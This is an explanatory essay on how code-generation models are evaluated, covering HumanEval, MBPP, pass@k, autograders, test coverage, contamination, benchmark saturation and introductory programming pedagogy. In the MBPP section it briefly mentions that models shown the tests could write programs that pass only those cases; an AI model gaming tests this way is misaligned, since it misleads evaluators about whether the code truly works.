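# Evaluating code generation in educational settings and on benchmarks such as HumanEval and MBPP

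## What is being compared when code generation is evaluated?

Code generation means producing a computer program from a description of what it should do. Large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and source code to predict what comes next, now do this routinely. Researchers compare these models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. HumanEval and MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems), both from 2021, are two of the most widely used. OpenAI's HumanEval has 164 hand-written problems, each of which requires one Python function. Google's MBPP has 974 short tasks that crowd workers wrote for entry-level programmers.

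Universities also set short programming tasks and often use software to mark them. A course exercise can look much like a benchmark problem, with a few sentences of English describing a function to write, but some researchers argue that the two measure different things. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of how answers are produced and scored.

### From a prompt to a pass or a fail

In *CSEPrompts*, one of the exercises that Raihan, Goswami and colleagues (2024) gave to eight models was to write a function named `capital_indexes`. It takes a string and returns a list of the positions of its capital letters. Python counts positions from 0, so the right answer for "HeLlO" is `[0, 2, 4]`.

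The prompt, meaning the text that goes into the model, consisted of the exercise between two stock sentences, one telling the model that it is a helpful assistant and one asking for a Python snippet. Every model got the same wording. The replies often mixed the program with explanations and pseudo-code, which the team removed by hand. What remains after such cleaning might look like this:

```python
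def capital_indexes(text):
    return [i for i, ch in enumerate(text) if ch.isupper()]
```

Next comes a set of unit tests. A unit test calls the function on a known input and compares the result with a known answer. Raihan and colleagues had at least five for each exercise, most of them from the website or course that supplied the exercise. Five tests for this one could be:

```python
assert capital_indexes("HeLlO") == [0, 2, 4]
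assert capital_indexes("ABC") == [0, 1, 2]
assert capital_indexes("abc") == []
assert capital_indexes("") == []
assert capital_indexes("HeHe") == [0, 2]
```

The program above passes all five tests. Solomon (2022) posted the same exercise on a forum in *Help me in this using python*. One of the answers, rewritten as a function, goes through the string and looks up the position of each capital letter with Python's `index` method. This works for "HeLlO", but `index` always finds the first occurrence of a letter, so "HeHe" gives `[0, 0]`. The program passes four of the five tests, which a benchmark counts as a failure, the same as an empty file. If the first test had been the only one, the program would have counted as correct.

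Functional correctness means that a program produces the right outputs on a set of tests, however it is written. Older evaluations compared the text of the generated program with that of a model answer, typically using BLEU, a machine translation score that rewards shared sequences of words. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), who introduced HumanEval in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, objected that a problem has a vast number of correct solutions and that most of them look nothing like the model answer. When they computed BLEU scores for programs written by their model Codex, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily. Later work has accepted this objection. For example, *CodeForge-MA* (2026), which describes a system for generating code in several languages, uses a code-specific relative of BLEU to follow training but never to choose between models.

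HumanEval follows the same steps with small changes. The prompt is the beginning of a Python file, with the function's first line and a description in quotation marks, which the model continues. Generation stops when the model starts something new, such as another function. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average. The programs run in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because they are unchecked and could damage the machine.

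### Pass@k

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a correct program on one run and a broken one on the next. The standard score takes account of this. Pass@k is the estimated chance that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. The obvious way to measure it is to generate k programs per problem and see whether any of them passes, but that estimate is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead generate a larger number n of programs (200 in their paper), count the number c that pass, and compute for each problem

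pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k programs that contain nothing but failures.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for `capital_indexes` and three pass. For k = 1, the fraction of groups containing only failures is 7/10, so pass@1 is 0.30, the proportion of correct programs. For k = 5, 21 of the 252 possible groups contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917. From k = 8 upwards, every group must include a success, so the estimate is 1. The benchmark score is the average over problems. If the model failed a second problem all ten times, the average pass@1 would be 0.15 and the average pass@5 would be 0.458.

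Chen and colleagues show that treating 0.3 as the true chance of success and computing 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5, which gives 0.832, underestimates on average. This method amounts to drawing five times from the same ten programs and putting each one back, so one failure can count several times. Their own formula is unbiased. If each program passes with probability p, all the programs in a given group of k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The fraction in the formula is the share of such groups in which every program fails, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k.

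The meaning of a pass@k score depends heavily on k, the number of programs generated per problem. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one program per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. The second figure assumes that someone can pick out the working program. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of a choice by an oracle that already knows the tests, and a programmer using an autocomplete tool has no such oracle. A version of Codex with further training on standalone functions solved 37.7% with one program and 77.5% when the oracle chose from a hundred. Choosing instead the program to which the model assigned the highest average probability gave 44.5%.

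Pass@1 is therefore the natural figure to compare with a student's work, and Raihan and colleagues report it in their 2024 paper. The paper wrongly describes pass@k as the number of attempts a model takes to pass all the tests, but this mistake has little effect on a comparison that uses only pass@1.

### Syntax and semantics

A failed test does not show what went wrong, and programs can go wrong in quite different ways. Here is the first:

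```python
def capital_indexes(text)
    return [i for i, ch in enumerate(text) if ch.isupper()]
```

The colon at the end of the first line is missing, so Python cannot parse the program (work out its structure) and reports a `SyntaxError` without running anything. Syntax is the set of rules for which strings of symbols count as programs in a language.

A model, Code Llama, wrote the next program. The exercise was to return the middle character of a string, or the middle two if the length is even. The program appears in Raihan, Goswami and colleagues' *On the Performance of Large Language Models on Introductory Programming Assignments*, a 2025 extension of their earlier work.

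```python
def mid(s):
    center = len(s) // 2
    return s[center] + s[center + 1]
```

This function parses, but calling it on "ab" raises an `IndexError` because the last line tries to read a third character that does not exist. The Python documentation's *Errors and Exceptions* uses the word "exceptions" for such errors, which Python detects only during execution.

The third program runs without complaint:

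```python
def capital_indexes(text):
    found = []
    for i, ch in enumerate(text):
        if ch.isupper():
            found.append(i)
    print(found)
```

A learner posted a version of it under EL-kariouny's *Python challenges 1* (2021) and asked why it was not a solution, since it seemed to do everything required. For "HeLlO" it prints `[0, 2, 4]` but does not return it. A Python function without a `return` statement returns `None`, so all five tests above fail.

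The learner had trouble with semantics, the rules for what a program does when it runs. The University of Waterloo's introductory textbook, *Think Python for CS114*, uses "semantic error" only for a program that runs but does something other than what its author meant. Strictly, the crash follows from semantic rules too, because one of Python's rules is that reading past the end of a string raises an exception. The same function can also crash on one input and return a wrong answer on another. Given "abcd", `mid` returns "cd" without raising an exception, although the middle two characters are "bc".

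Python reports a missing colon without any tests, but detecting that "cd" is the wrong answer requires them, because nothing in the program records what its author wanted. Each program either passes or fails the tests, so a missing colon, a crash and confusing `print` with `return` all lower pass@1 by the same amount.

### Courses and autograders

A teacher would care about the difference between those three programs. Most students first meet them in an introductory programming course, often called CS1. *A Global Survey of Introductory Programming Courses*, by Mason, Simon and colleagues, covered 91 such courses at 84 institutions, with more than 40,000 students. The content is fairly standard. The Python course that Zhang, Burte and colleagues (2025) studied at five American community colleges in *Auto-grader Feedback Utilization and Its Impacts* starts with types, variables and functions,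 then moves on to loops, conditionals and strings, then to lists, dictionaries and other data structures, and then to classes. Most of the units are named after language features rather than problems that a program might solve.

These courses often use autograders, software that marks submitted programs, usually by running tests. *Automated Grading and Feedback Tools for Programming Education (2023)*, a systematic review, found that 66% of the research it covered assessed correctness alone. Autograders and benchmarks are similar in this respect and can misjudge work in the same ways. One of the graders in *Explain Your Code* (2026), a study of three university exercises, awarded points only for exact output matches, so a program with sound logic could score zero because it printed its output in the wrong format.

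Autograders still differ from benchmarks. An autograder can give partial credit or a message such as "4 of 20 test cases failed", an example from *DOMtutor* (2026), which presents an autograder for logic courses. It also lets students try again. The 199 students in Zhang and colleagues' study averaged 66 submissions each over five projects, with feedback available within seconds. Pass@1 allows a model one attempt, while pass@5 allows five independent attempts with no feedback between them.

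Some autograders also check how a program works. *Accelerating Accurate Assignment Authoring Using Solution-Generated Autograders* (Challen and Nordick, 2025) describes one that runs the teacher's solution and the student's program on random inputs and compares their behaviour. To decide how many inputs are enough, it plants small errors in copies of the teacher's solution, such as `<=` in place of `<`, and adds inputs until it has caught every faulty copy. For a function that checks whether three numbers are in increasing order, it took 21 inputs to catch all nine faulty copies. The autograder can also reject programs that would pass on functional correctness alone, such as one that calls a built-in sorting method when the exercise is to write one, or one that uses a loop where the teacher's solution is recursive, meaning that the function calls itself.

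### The claim that the two kinds of task differ

In 2024 Raihan and colleagues wrote that HumanEval, MBPP and similar datasets focus not on educational tasks but on "mostly common tasks that occur in software development or other aspects". They wrote that educational tasks require "in-depth knowledge of the specific programming language" and test whether the solver understands its syntax and semantics. The 2025 paper repeats the point more firmly, describing the existing benchmarks as containing "general-purpose coding tasks relevant to software development" and dropping the vague "or other aspects".

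Neither passage supports its contrast with a classification of the benchmark tasks, and the contrast is not obvious at first look. One of the HumanEval problems that Chen and colleagues print asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. `capital_indexes` looks like the same kind of problem, and a reader who did not know the sources would struggle to say which of the two came from a course.

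The claim also runs together three questions that could have different answers:

- Are HumanEval and MBPP about software development? This concerns the content of the tasks, and the way to settle it is to read them and compare them with what developers do.
- Do course tasks demand something different? They might, even if the benchmarks turn out to have little to do with software development. An exercise that obliges the solver to use recursion demands something that `capital_indexes` does not.
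- Does the difference change what we conclude about models? Two sets of tasks can differ in purpose and still put the same models at the top. Scores can also diverge for reasons that have nothing to do with knowledge of Python. In the 2024 collection, the exercises from online courses average 158 tokens (words or pieces of words) and those from coding websites 28, so a gap between the two might reflect no more than the amount of text a model has to follow.

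## What do HumanEval and MBPP test, and how close is it to software development?

HumanEval and MBPP both originally tested one narrow skill, writing a short Python function from a description. Two teams built them independently in the same summer, for somewhat different reasons.

### HumanEval

Chen and colleagues created HumanEval to test Codex, which they had trained on Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers as they work, used descendants of Codex. HumanEval resembles what such a tool does, because the model must complete a function given its first line and its docstring, the description that Python programmers put at the top.

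The team wrote all 164 problems by hand because training data drawn from so much of GitHub probably includes solutions to many published exercises. For example, more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site that was the source of some problems in APPS, another benchmark of the time.

Each HumanEval problem comes with a reference solution and an average of 7.7 tests. Some later papers give the average as three, which is MBPP's figure. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, count an average of 9.6 for HumanEval, because four of the problems compare the program with the reference solution on more than a hundred random inputs. Without those four, their average is 7.3.

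One of the problems is a function called `solution`. It takes a list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd numbers that stand in even positions. The docstring adds three examples, such as 12 for `[5, 8, 7, 1]`. Counting from 0, the even positions in that list hold 5 and 7. A correct answer could be:

```python
def solution(lst):
    total = 0
    for position in range(0, len(lst), 2):
        if lst[position] % 2 == 1:
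            total += lst[position]
    return total
```

A single attempt by Codex had a 90% chance of passing a HumanEval problem that asks for a function to add 1 to every number in a list, a 17% chance on a second problem, and a 0.5% chance on a third about scrambled text. The third prompt contains a finished function that scrambles a string by rotating each group of three characters, and the model has to write the function that undoes it. It is the only one of the three that requires working from existing code.

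Chen and colleagues say that the HumanEval problems assess language comprehension, reasoning, algorithms and simple mathematics, and compare some to easy questions in a software job interview. They defend scoring answers with tests by arguing that developers judge new code the same way. This argument supports the scoring method, but it does not show that the problems resemble software development.

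### MBPP

In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues at Google (2021) wanted to know whether general language models could write Python at all. Models had done poorly on programming contest problems. The team suspected that the wording of these problems hides the algorithm needed to solve them, and wanted plain, literal descriptions instead.

Crowd workers with basic knowledge of Python wrote the MBPP problems. Each worker wrote a short problem statement, a function that solves it and three tests. The function had to run by itself and print nothing, and the statement had to be clear enough for a person to code from without asking questions. The workers could look things up on the internet.

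The statements are usually one sentence long. The median reference solution has five lines, and the longest has 50. Austin and colleagues tagged a random sample of 100 problems, allowing several tags per problem. They found that 58% were mathematical (such as the volume of a sphere), 43% involved lists, 19% involved strings and 2% centred on any other data structure. One task is to check whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. The prompt includes the tests:

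```python
assert check(70) == False
assert check(23) == False
assert check(73) == True
```

The reverse of 73 is 37, and twice 37 minus one is 73. Two lines are enough:

```python
def check(n):
    return n == 2 * int(str(n)[::-1]) - 1
```

Because the model sees the tests, it could write a program that works only for those three cases. Austin and colleagues ran the programs on further tests and found that this happened only occasionally.

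Badly written problems were a bigger issue. One asks for the number of squares in a rectangle without saying what that means. Others have odd conventions, such as passing a list and its length separately. The team checked and edited 426 problems by hand. On 100 problems that exist in both versions, the model's score rose from 63% to 79% after the editing, so a good part of its apparent programming failures came from having to guess what the question meant.

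MBPP's stated target, entry-level programmers, sits badly with any account of it as a sample of professional work.

### Which parts of Python the benchmarks use

The tasks can still be compared directly with professional code, as Ahasanuzzaman, Adams and colleagues (2026) did for language features in *Assessing and Improving the Representativeness of Code Generation Benchmarks Using Knowledge Units*. They define a knowledge unit as a group of related things a programmer can do with a language. For example, the exception handling unit covers catching errors, raising them and cleaning up afterwards.

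The team asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to list the units of Python, and kept asking for more until it repeated itself. They removed the units that belonged to external libraries, which left 20, and checked that these covered the topics of the Python Institute's certification exams.

The same model then counted how often each unit occurs in the reference solutions for HumanEval and MBPP, and in 7,573 Python files representing professional work. The files came from 30 open-source projects, half run by organisations and half utilities. Two of the researchers labelled the HumanEval solutions and 200 project files by hand, and the model was 93% accurate against their labels.

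Only 10 of the 20 units occur in the benchmarks, the same 10 in both. The table gives each unit's share of all instances counted, in percent. The figures for projects are medians.

| Unit | HumanEval | MBPP | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 40.21 | 36.89 | 29.06 |
| Variables | 26.30 | 26.35 | 21.89 |
| Functions | 4.02 | 18.14 | 10.73 |
| Conditions | 13.57 | 7.73 | 10.20 |
| Classes and objects | 0 | 0 | 8.17 |
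| Loops | 8.13 | 6.39 | 5.25 |
| Exception handling | 0.10 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

The other nine missing units are file handling, networking, databases, concurrency (doing several things at once), serialization (converting data for storage or transmission), decorators, context managers, generators and closures. Together they make up only about 4.5% of the instances in a typical project.

The table gives functions a share of 4.02% in HumanEval, against 18.14% in MBPP, which looks wrong because every HumanEval problem asks for a function. This is probably because HumanEval puts the first line of the function in the prompt, so the reference solution contains only the body, and the counting model never received the line that defines the function. If so, the gap between the two benchmarks in this category comes from the file format.

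These shares count instances, so operators, which occur on almost every line of any program, will always dominate them. A class may appear once in a file and organise everything else in it, so the 8.17% for classes probably understates how much of professional Python depends on them. The same goes for files and databases. On the other hand, a reference solution shows only one way of solving a problem, so a feature's absence from it doesn't prove that the feature is useless for the task.

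Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues also used the Gini index to measure how evenly each unit is spread. The index is 0 if every file or task has an equal amount and close to 1 if a few have nearly all of it. For exception handling, it is 0.32 in the projects and above 0.85 in both benchmarks. This is weaker evidence than the table because it compares whole files with solutions of a few lines, which have little room for variety.

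None of this affects the main finding. A model could score 100% on both benchmarks without ever defining a class or opening a file.

### Do the missing features explain lower scores?

Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues went further and argued that the benchmarks overstate the models' ability. To show this, they had GPT-4o-mini write 440 new tasks covering the 10 missing units and exception handling, an average of 40 per unit. For each task, the model received a source file from one of the 30 projects that used the unit heavily, and had to produce a description, a solution and at least five tests. The researchers kept a task only if GPT-4o judged the solution suitable and the solution used the intended unit, ran, and passed its own tests. They then read 110 of the tasks and found them meaningful and in line with the unit.

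Adding these tasks to the benchmarks brought the mix of units closer to that of the projects. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon distance. For two distributions P and Q, with M as their average, it is

d(P, Q) = √( ½ Σ Pᵢ log₂(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log₂(Qᵢ/Mᵢ) )

where the sums run over the 20 units. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. The distance between HumanEval and the projects fell from 0.335 to 0.118, and for MBPP it fell from 0.319 to 0.122.

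A unit that a benchmark lacks adds half of its share in the projects to the sum under the square root in the distance formula. The ten missing units have a combined share of about 13%, so they add about 0.06. HumanEval's distance is 0.335, so its whole sum is 0.335 squared, or 0.11. More than half of the sum therefore comes from the missing units, and filling those gaps was bound to shrink the distance. The team kept adding tasks until a statistical test no longer found a difference from the projects.

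The seven models tested, from the 8-billion-parameter Granite3 to GPT-4o-mini, also scored lower on the enlarged HumanEval than on the original. Across pass@1, pass@3 and pass@5, their scores fell by between 12.54% and 44.82% in relative terms. GPT-4o-mini's pass@1, for example, went from 0.89 to 0.63. On MBPP, where 440 extra tasks make less difference to a set of 974, the drops were between 4.02% and 15.61%.

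Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues conclude that the neglected units are hard for models, but a simpler explanation is that the new tasks are harder whatever features they use. The prompt that produced them asked for medium to hard difficulty and at least six to eight sub-goals per task, whereas an MBPP problem is one sentence long. The study does not include tasks from the same process about loops or conditions, which the benchmarks already cover well. If models did badly on those too, the length and wording of the tasks would be the cause.

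GPT-4o-mini wrote the tasks, and each accepted solution passed its tests, but on a fresh attempt the model solved only 46% of them. Two examples in the paper suggest that the wording is at fault, since a competent programmer could follow the instructions and still fail. In one, about concurrency, the function is declared to return a list of numbers, but according to the description it should return their sum. In the other, the solver is supposed to record how many valid numbers a function has found, but the reference solution prints each piece of text instead.

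The scores for individual units are also odd. Six of the seven models solved 82% or 83% of the generator tasks, including Mixtral, the weakest of them on HumanEval. GPT-3.5-Turbo solved none, though it solved 71% of the decorator tasks and 69% of HumanEval. A mismatch between its answers and the format the tests expected seems more likely than an inability to write generators.

The paper's combined scores also seem too high. If GPT-4o-mini solved 89% of HumanEval's 164 problems and 46% of the 440 new ones, its combined score should be about 58%, but the paper reports 63%. The other models' combined scores are also too high, which would happen if fewer new tasks had gone into the average.

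So the count of features holds, but the explanation of the drop is not yet established. It is still quite plausible that models are worse at databases than at adding up lists. A cleaner test would need tasks that people wrote and labelled by feature. *CodeEval* (2026) is a step in that direction, with labels for topic, difficulty and whether the answer is a function or a class.

### Tests that let wrong programs through

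Even within the half of Python that the benchmarks cover, a program can pass the tests and still be wrong. Liu and colleagues built EvalPlus to find out how often this happens with HumanEval. It asks ChatGPT for about 30 interesting inputs per problem, then makes small changes that keep each input's type, such as adding 1 to a number or removing or repeating an item in a list, until there are around a thousand. Each program must give the same output as a reference solution on all of them. The resulting benchmark, HumanEval+, has an average of 764 tests per problem, about 80 times as many as HumanEval.

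Some programs that had passed the original tests failed on new ones. In one problem, the program must return the common elements of two lists, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's program found and sorted the elements, but its last line turned the sorted list into a set, which has no fixed order. In the original tests the numbers happened to come out sorted anyway, but when both lists are `[6, 8, 1]`, they come out as 8, 1, 6 in the standard version of Python.

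When each model wrote one program per problem, GPT-4's score dropped from 88.4% on HumanEval to 76.2% on HumanEval+, and ChatGPT's dropped from 73.2% to 63.4%. The ranking also changed. Two open models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, were level with ChatGPT or behind it on HumanEval but ahead of it on HumanEval+.

Liu and colleagues also found mistakes in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions, which is 11% of the problems. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. The solution for checking dates rejects 31 December 1999, an error that none of the original tests caught. It lacks the brackets needed to make Python evaluate `or` before `and`.

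Those are errors that a reviewer would be expected to catch in professional code. HumanEval did not catch them in its own.

### Answers that the models have already seen

A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or solutions appear in a model's training data. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two large public training collections, the Pile and the Stack, for programs that match the reference solutions. They compared the text character by character, then used a plagiarism detector made for education, which ignores differences in names and spacing, to compare the structure of the closest matches. They counted a solution as seen if either comparison gave a perfect match.

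| Collection | HumanEval solutions seen | MBPP solutions seen |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 12.2% | 3.6% |
| The Stack | 18.9% | 20.8% |

The Pile dates from 2020 and HumanEval from 2021, so the HumanEval matches in the Pile must be functions that people had already written for their own purposes, not leaks from the benchmark. The problems are so ordinary that the same few lines of code turn up again and again. One MBPP solution, which checks whether all the items in a list are different, has the same structure as a function in the Stack that checks a property of a graph.

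OpenAI wrote HumanEval's problems by hand, which prevents copying but does not make simple functions new. MBPP has a further weakness because its problem writers could consult the internet. Riddell and colleagues show an MBPP solution that is almost identical to a program from the Stack, down to the variable names, which suggests a common source.

Benchmark problems have also leaked into training data. *The Stack* (2022) searched its training data for the exact text of the prompts and found HumanEval problems in every subset and MBPP problems in some. Riddell and colleagues still found matches in the Stack after its makers had tried to remove both benchmarks.

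StarCoderBase, a model trained on the Stack, solved 41.6% of the MBPP test problems, but only 33.8% after Riddell and colleagues removed those with a perfect match in the training data. On HumanEval its score fell from 30.5% to 22.6%. The removed MBPP problems were not easier in themselves, since models trained on the Pile generally did worse on them than on the others. This comparison is less useful for HumanEval because the Pile and the Stack contain many of the same solutions. It is therefore hard to tell whether StarCoderBase did better on the removed HumanEval problems because it had seen them or because they were easier, and their familiarity and ease may have the same cause.

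Riddell and colleagues compared three models and found that the gaps between them narrowed but their ranking stayed the same. They acknowledge that three models are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

Estimates like these are harder to make for newer models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its own models, looked for runs of eight matching tokens between benchmarks and training data. It found so much overlap for HumanEval and MBPP that it could not estimate the effect on scores. Some of this overlap is probably harmless, because short Python functions share a lot of boilerplate. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) points out that benchmarks can also influence models indirectly, through training data generated by other models or because developers keep whichever version of a model scores best.

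### Scores near the ceiling

In 2021 the best single-attempt score on HumanEval was 37.7%. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 88.4%. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, scored 89% in the study of knowledge units. Scores this high leave little room to tell strong models apart, especially since each of the 164 problems is worth 0.6 percentage points.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to its ceiling and the differences between them are no larger than chance would produce. They name HumanEval as an example. Their index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap. A value near 1 means the top five models are indistinguishable.

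Suppose the best model solved 97% of HumanEval and the fifth best 93%. If each problem counts as an independent trial, the standard error of the difference is 2.4 points, so the 4-point gap is smaller than the roughly 4.7 points needed to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

Akhtar and colleagues are stricter. They use the square root of the number of problems, about 13 for HumanEval, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the rest. This gives the example an index of 0.80, which they class as high saturation. Using all 164 problems would give 0.06, which they class as low. When they tested this choice on their 60 benchmarks, the order hardly changed, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class. Their main result, that 29 of the 60 are highly saturated, therefore depends a good deal on this choice.

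The best predictors of saturation were a benchmark's age and a small number of test items. HumanEval is old and has few items. Keeping the test items private made no visible difference, but this is weak evidence because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private.

*MultiPL-E* (2022), which translated both benchmarks into other programming languages, found MBPP easier than HumanEval for all but 6 of 57 combinations of model and language. In more recent tests by Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues, however, all seven models have a higher pass@1 on HumanEval. GPT-4o-mini gets 89% on HumanEval and 72% on MBPP. The unclear problems that Austin and colleagues found in MBPP may explain part of this, because better programming ability doesn't help a model guess what "the number of squares in a rectangle" means. MBPP could therefore stop distinguishing between models at scores well below 100%.

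Akhtar and colleagues note that if a benchmark measures what it should, saturation means that models have mastered the task. This has surely happened to some extent here. In 2023, GPT-4 already solved 76% of the problems on HumanEval+, which has far harsher tests than HumanEval. Strong models can write short, well-specified Python functions, and another point on HumanEval is no further evidence of that.

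### Who still uses them

Results on HumanEval and MBPP were the most reported on public code leaderboards in 2024, according to *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*. *PythonSaga* (2024), which criticizes both benchmarks, lists Claude 3, then Anthropic's newest family of models, among the models evaluated on them.

In 2026, HumanEval and MBPP appear in research on smaller or unusual models. *AnCoder* (2026) uses both for a diffusion model, which refines a whole program in steps instead of writing it from left to right. Besides pass@1, it reports the share of programs that Python can parse, which separates syntax errors from other errors. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), a study of how to train models from scratch, uses HumanEval, MBPP and the tougher tests of EvalPlus. HumanEval is still useful for comparing training recipes for small models, because it takes little compute to run and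 the models do not all score 95%.

Reports on the strongest models have been moving away from saturated benchmarks. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no score for MMLU, a general knowledge test, or for MATH-500. It adds that developers may leave out a score for other reasons, such as cost. Neither is a coding benchmark, but HumanEval is also saturated, and I expect reports to stop including it too.

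An old benchmark may still be useful for evaluating strong models if researchers look at more than the score. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that the transcripts of correctly solved problems still contain information about how a model will do on harder ones.

### Benchmarks built from real projects

Repository-level benchmarks start from an existing software project with many files. The best known is SWE-bench, by Jimenez and colleagues. Each task gives the model a GitHub issue, typically a user's bug report or request for a change, and the project's code from before the change. The model has to edit the project. The scoring software then checks that tests that failed before the developers' own fix now pass, and that tests that passed before still pass.

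SWE-bench also scores functional correctness, but nearly everything else is different. In `solution`, the prompt contains all the available information, and the answer goes in one place. In SWE-bench, the solver must find which of perhaps hundreds of files is responsible, understand code that other people wrote, and change it without breaking anything else. The issue may be vague because its author wrote it to report a problem, not to test a solver.

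Other benchmarks fall in between. Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues list ClassEval, whose 100 tasks each ask for a whole class, and CoderEval, with 230 Python and 230 Java tasks from open-source projects. DevEval has 1,874 tasks from 117 repositories. HumanEvo restores each project to its state before the relevant change, so that the surrounding code cannot reveal the answer.

These benchmarks also have problems. Akhtar and colleagues report that OpenAI found flaws in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that human reviewers had checked. Many of the tasks that models often fail have tests that reject correct solutions. A test can be too narrow, for example by requiring a detail that the issue never mentions, or too wide, by checking behaviour that nobody asked for. OpenAI also concluded that scores increasingly reflect how much of the projects a model has seen in training.

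HumanEval's thin tests let wrong programs pass, which raises scores, while the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified reject correct programs, which lowers them. Contamination raises scores on both, and it is hard to avoid with SWE-bench because the projects and the developers' fixes are public. By 2026, a high score on SWE-bench Verified is weaker evidence than it was, and a failure may come from a faulty test. Akhtar and colleagues recommend introducing new tasks at regular intervals, which would help keep benchmarks current and limit contamination, though new tasks can still have faulty tests.

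### Does "software development" describe HumanEval and MBPP?

HumanEval and MBPP resemble software development only loosely. Raihan and colleagues called the tasks in these benchmarks common in software development, with some reason. Developers do write small functions, and most professional code uses the operators, conditions and loops found in HumanEval. Austin and colleagues remark that the irregular examples in HumanEval's prompts resemble the docstrings of real software, whereas MBPP always gives three tests in the same form.

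Developers write small functions as parts of a program, but the functions in HumanEval and MBPP stand alone. The solver never has to read a project or decide where code should go, and almost never works on something that somebody else has started. No reference solution contains a class. People with basic Python knowledge wrote MBPP for entry-level programmers, and more than half of its problems are mathematical. "Short programming exercises" describes both benchmarks better than "software development".

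That weakens the contrast Raihan and colleagues draw, because they describe one side of it inaccurately, but it doesn't show that their course exercises are the same as HumanEval's problems. The Python course that Zhang and colleagues studied ends with classes, which neither benchmark covers, so in that respect a beginners' course requires more of the language than HumanEval does.

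## What is a programming exercise in a course meant to show?

In *A Closer Look at Tracing, Explaining and Code Writing Skills*, Venables, Tan and Lister describe an exam question that asked students finishing a first semester of Java to print the sum of the numbers from 1 to n for every n from 1 to 20, so the output begins 1, 3, 6. Nobody needed the sums, and the programs were useful only for showing the examiner what the students had learned. In ordinary software development, someone needs the program, and what its writer learned matters little as long as it works.

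The examiners therefore gave three of the seven points for the calculation and one each for printing the right heading, setting up the variable that holds the sum, the loop and the print statement. A student who forgot the heading could still get six, though the same program would have failed a benchmark. The examiners took five or more points as a sign that a student had grasped the problem.

Teachers use exercises to find out what each student knows, and learners use them to find out what they don't understand. As Xie, Davidson and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Item Response Theory Evaluation of a Language-Independent CS1 Knowledge Assessment*, researchers also use them to check whether a way of teaching works. Much of the work is practice. In the introductory course that Vadaparty, Smith and colleagues (2025) describe in *Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes*,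 homework, labs, quizzes and participation make up 35% of the grade, and projects and exams make up the other 65%. In *The Robots are Here*, Prather, Becker and colleagues (2023) say that decades of evidence support having beginners write many small programs and marking them automatically. They add that language models may have made this approach obsolete because the models solve such problems so easily.

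### The skills inside a short program

In 2001 a working group led by McCracken had students at four universities write a program, and almost all of them did badly. The group suspected that the students were weak at problem solving. Lister, Adams and colleagues (2004), in *A multi-national study of reading and tracing skills in novice programmers*, tested a simpler explanation, that students could not follow code, using multiple-choice questions that required no problem solving. In some, students worked out by hand what a variable would hold after some code had run, and in others they picked a missing line. According to Lopez, Whalley and colleagues (2008), in *Relationships between reading, tracing and writing skills in introductory programming*, about a quarter of the students did no better than guessing. Students who cannot trace a loop by hand are unlikely to be able to write one.

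*A theory of instruction for introductory programming skills* (Xie, Loksa and colleagues, 2019) divides what beginners learn into four skills. Its example is swapping the values of two variables, which takes three lines: `temp = x`, `x = y`, `y = temp`.

| | What the language does | What the code is for |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Trace the three lines and say what each variable holds at the end | Recognise that the lines swap two values |
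| Writing | Turn "set x to 1" into `x = 1` | See that a problem calls for a swap, then plan and write it |

The right-hand column covers patterns, which are reusable pieces of code with a known purpose. The theory calls them templates. Xie and colleagues recommend teaching students to read code before they write it, and teaching the language before the patterns.

This division helps explain the faulty versions of `capital_indexes`. Leaving out a colon is a mistake in writing syntax. Using `print` where the program needs `return` suggests that the learner can write Python but cannot yet predict what it does. According to the theory, a student with the opposite weakness would write code that follows a roughly sensible plan but does not run.

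The theory deliberately leaves out debugging and problems that need a pattern the learner has never seen. Its first trial had only nine novices, who all spent up to three hours with the same explanations. Five practised all four skills and four practised only writing. The five completed more of the exercises and made fewer errors on the final test. With groups this small, one or two quick learners could produce the difference, and the researchers did no significance tests.

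### How closely the skills go together

There is much more evidence that the skills are linked. Lopez and colleagues analysed the Java exams of 38 students at the end of a first semester. The students averaged 79% on basic terms and syntax, 48% on tracing loops, 40% on explaining code in plain English and 37% on writing it. Good students tend to do well at most things, so the researchers made a rough adjustment by subtracting the part of each score that an essay question predicted. After this adjustment, writing had a correlation of 0.63 with loop tracing and 0.56 with explaining, which means that tracing accounted for 39% of the variation in writing scores and explaining for 31%.

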